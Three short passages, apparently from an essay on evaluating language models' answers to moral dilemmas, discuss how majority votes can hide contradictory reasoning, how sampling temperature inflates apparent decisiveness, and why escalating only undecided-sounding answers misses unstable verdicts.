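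A majority vote can count responses as agreeing even when their reasons contradict each other. *Incoherent by Design* (2026) translated several responses to one dilemma into formal logic. The dilemma was whether to show leniency to a remorseful employee whose repeated violations met the criteria for dismissal. In one response, following the policy was the only morally correct action, which ruled out exploring alternatives. In another, exploring alternatives was a universal obligation. Two such responses could still end in the same recommendation.

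A split measures how often the model gives each answer at a particular temperature, but users may also mistake it for a measure of how likely the act is to be right. In the earlier example, the same scores would produce a split of 73 percent in favour at a temperature of 1 and 92 percent at 0.4. A provider could therefore make its model look more decisive by lowering the temperature. Publishing the temperature and the number of samples with the split would help, as would using the same settings for every model being compared.

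A content filter has to remove a post or leave it up, but it could send near ties to a person. Huang similarly argues that a deployed system should escalate free-text answers that show no clear commitment, rather than force them into a yes or a no. The separate model that classified the decisions gave this label to 1 or 2 percent of the answers. But the models committed themselves in 97.5 percent of their free-text answers, on dilemmas where many of them changed their answer with the form of the question. A system that escalated only the answers that sounded undecided would therefore miss most of the unstable verdicts. To find them, it would have to compare answers across several wordings.
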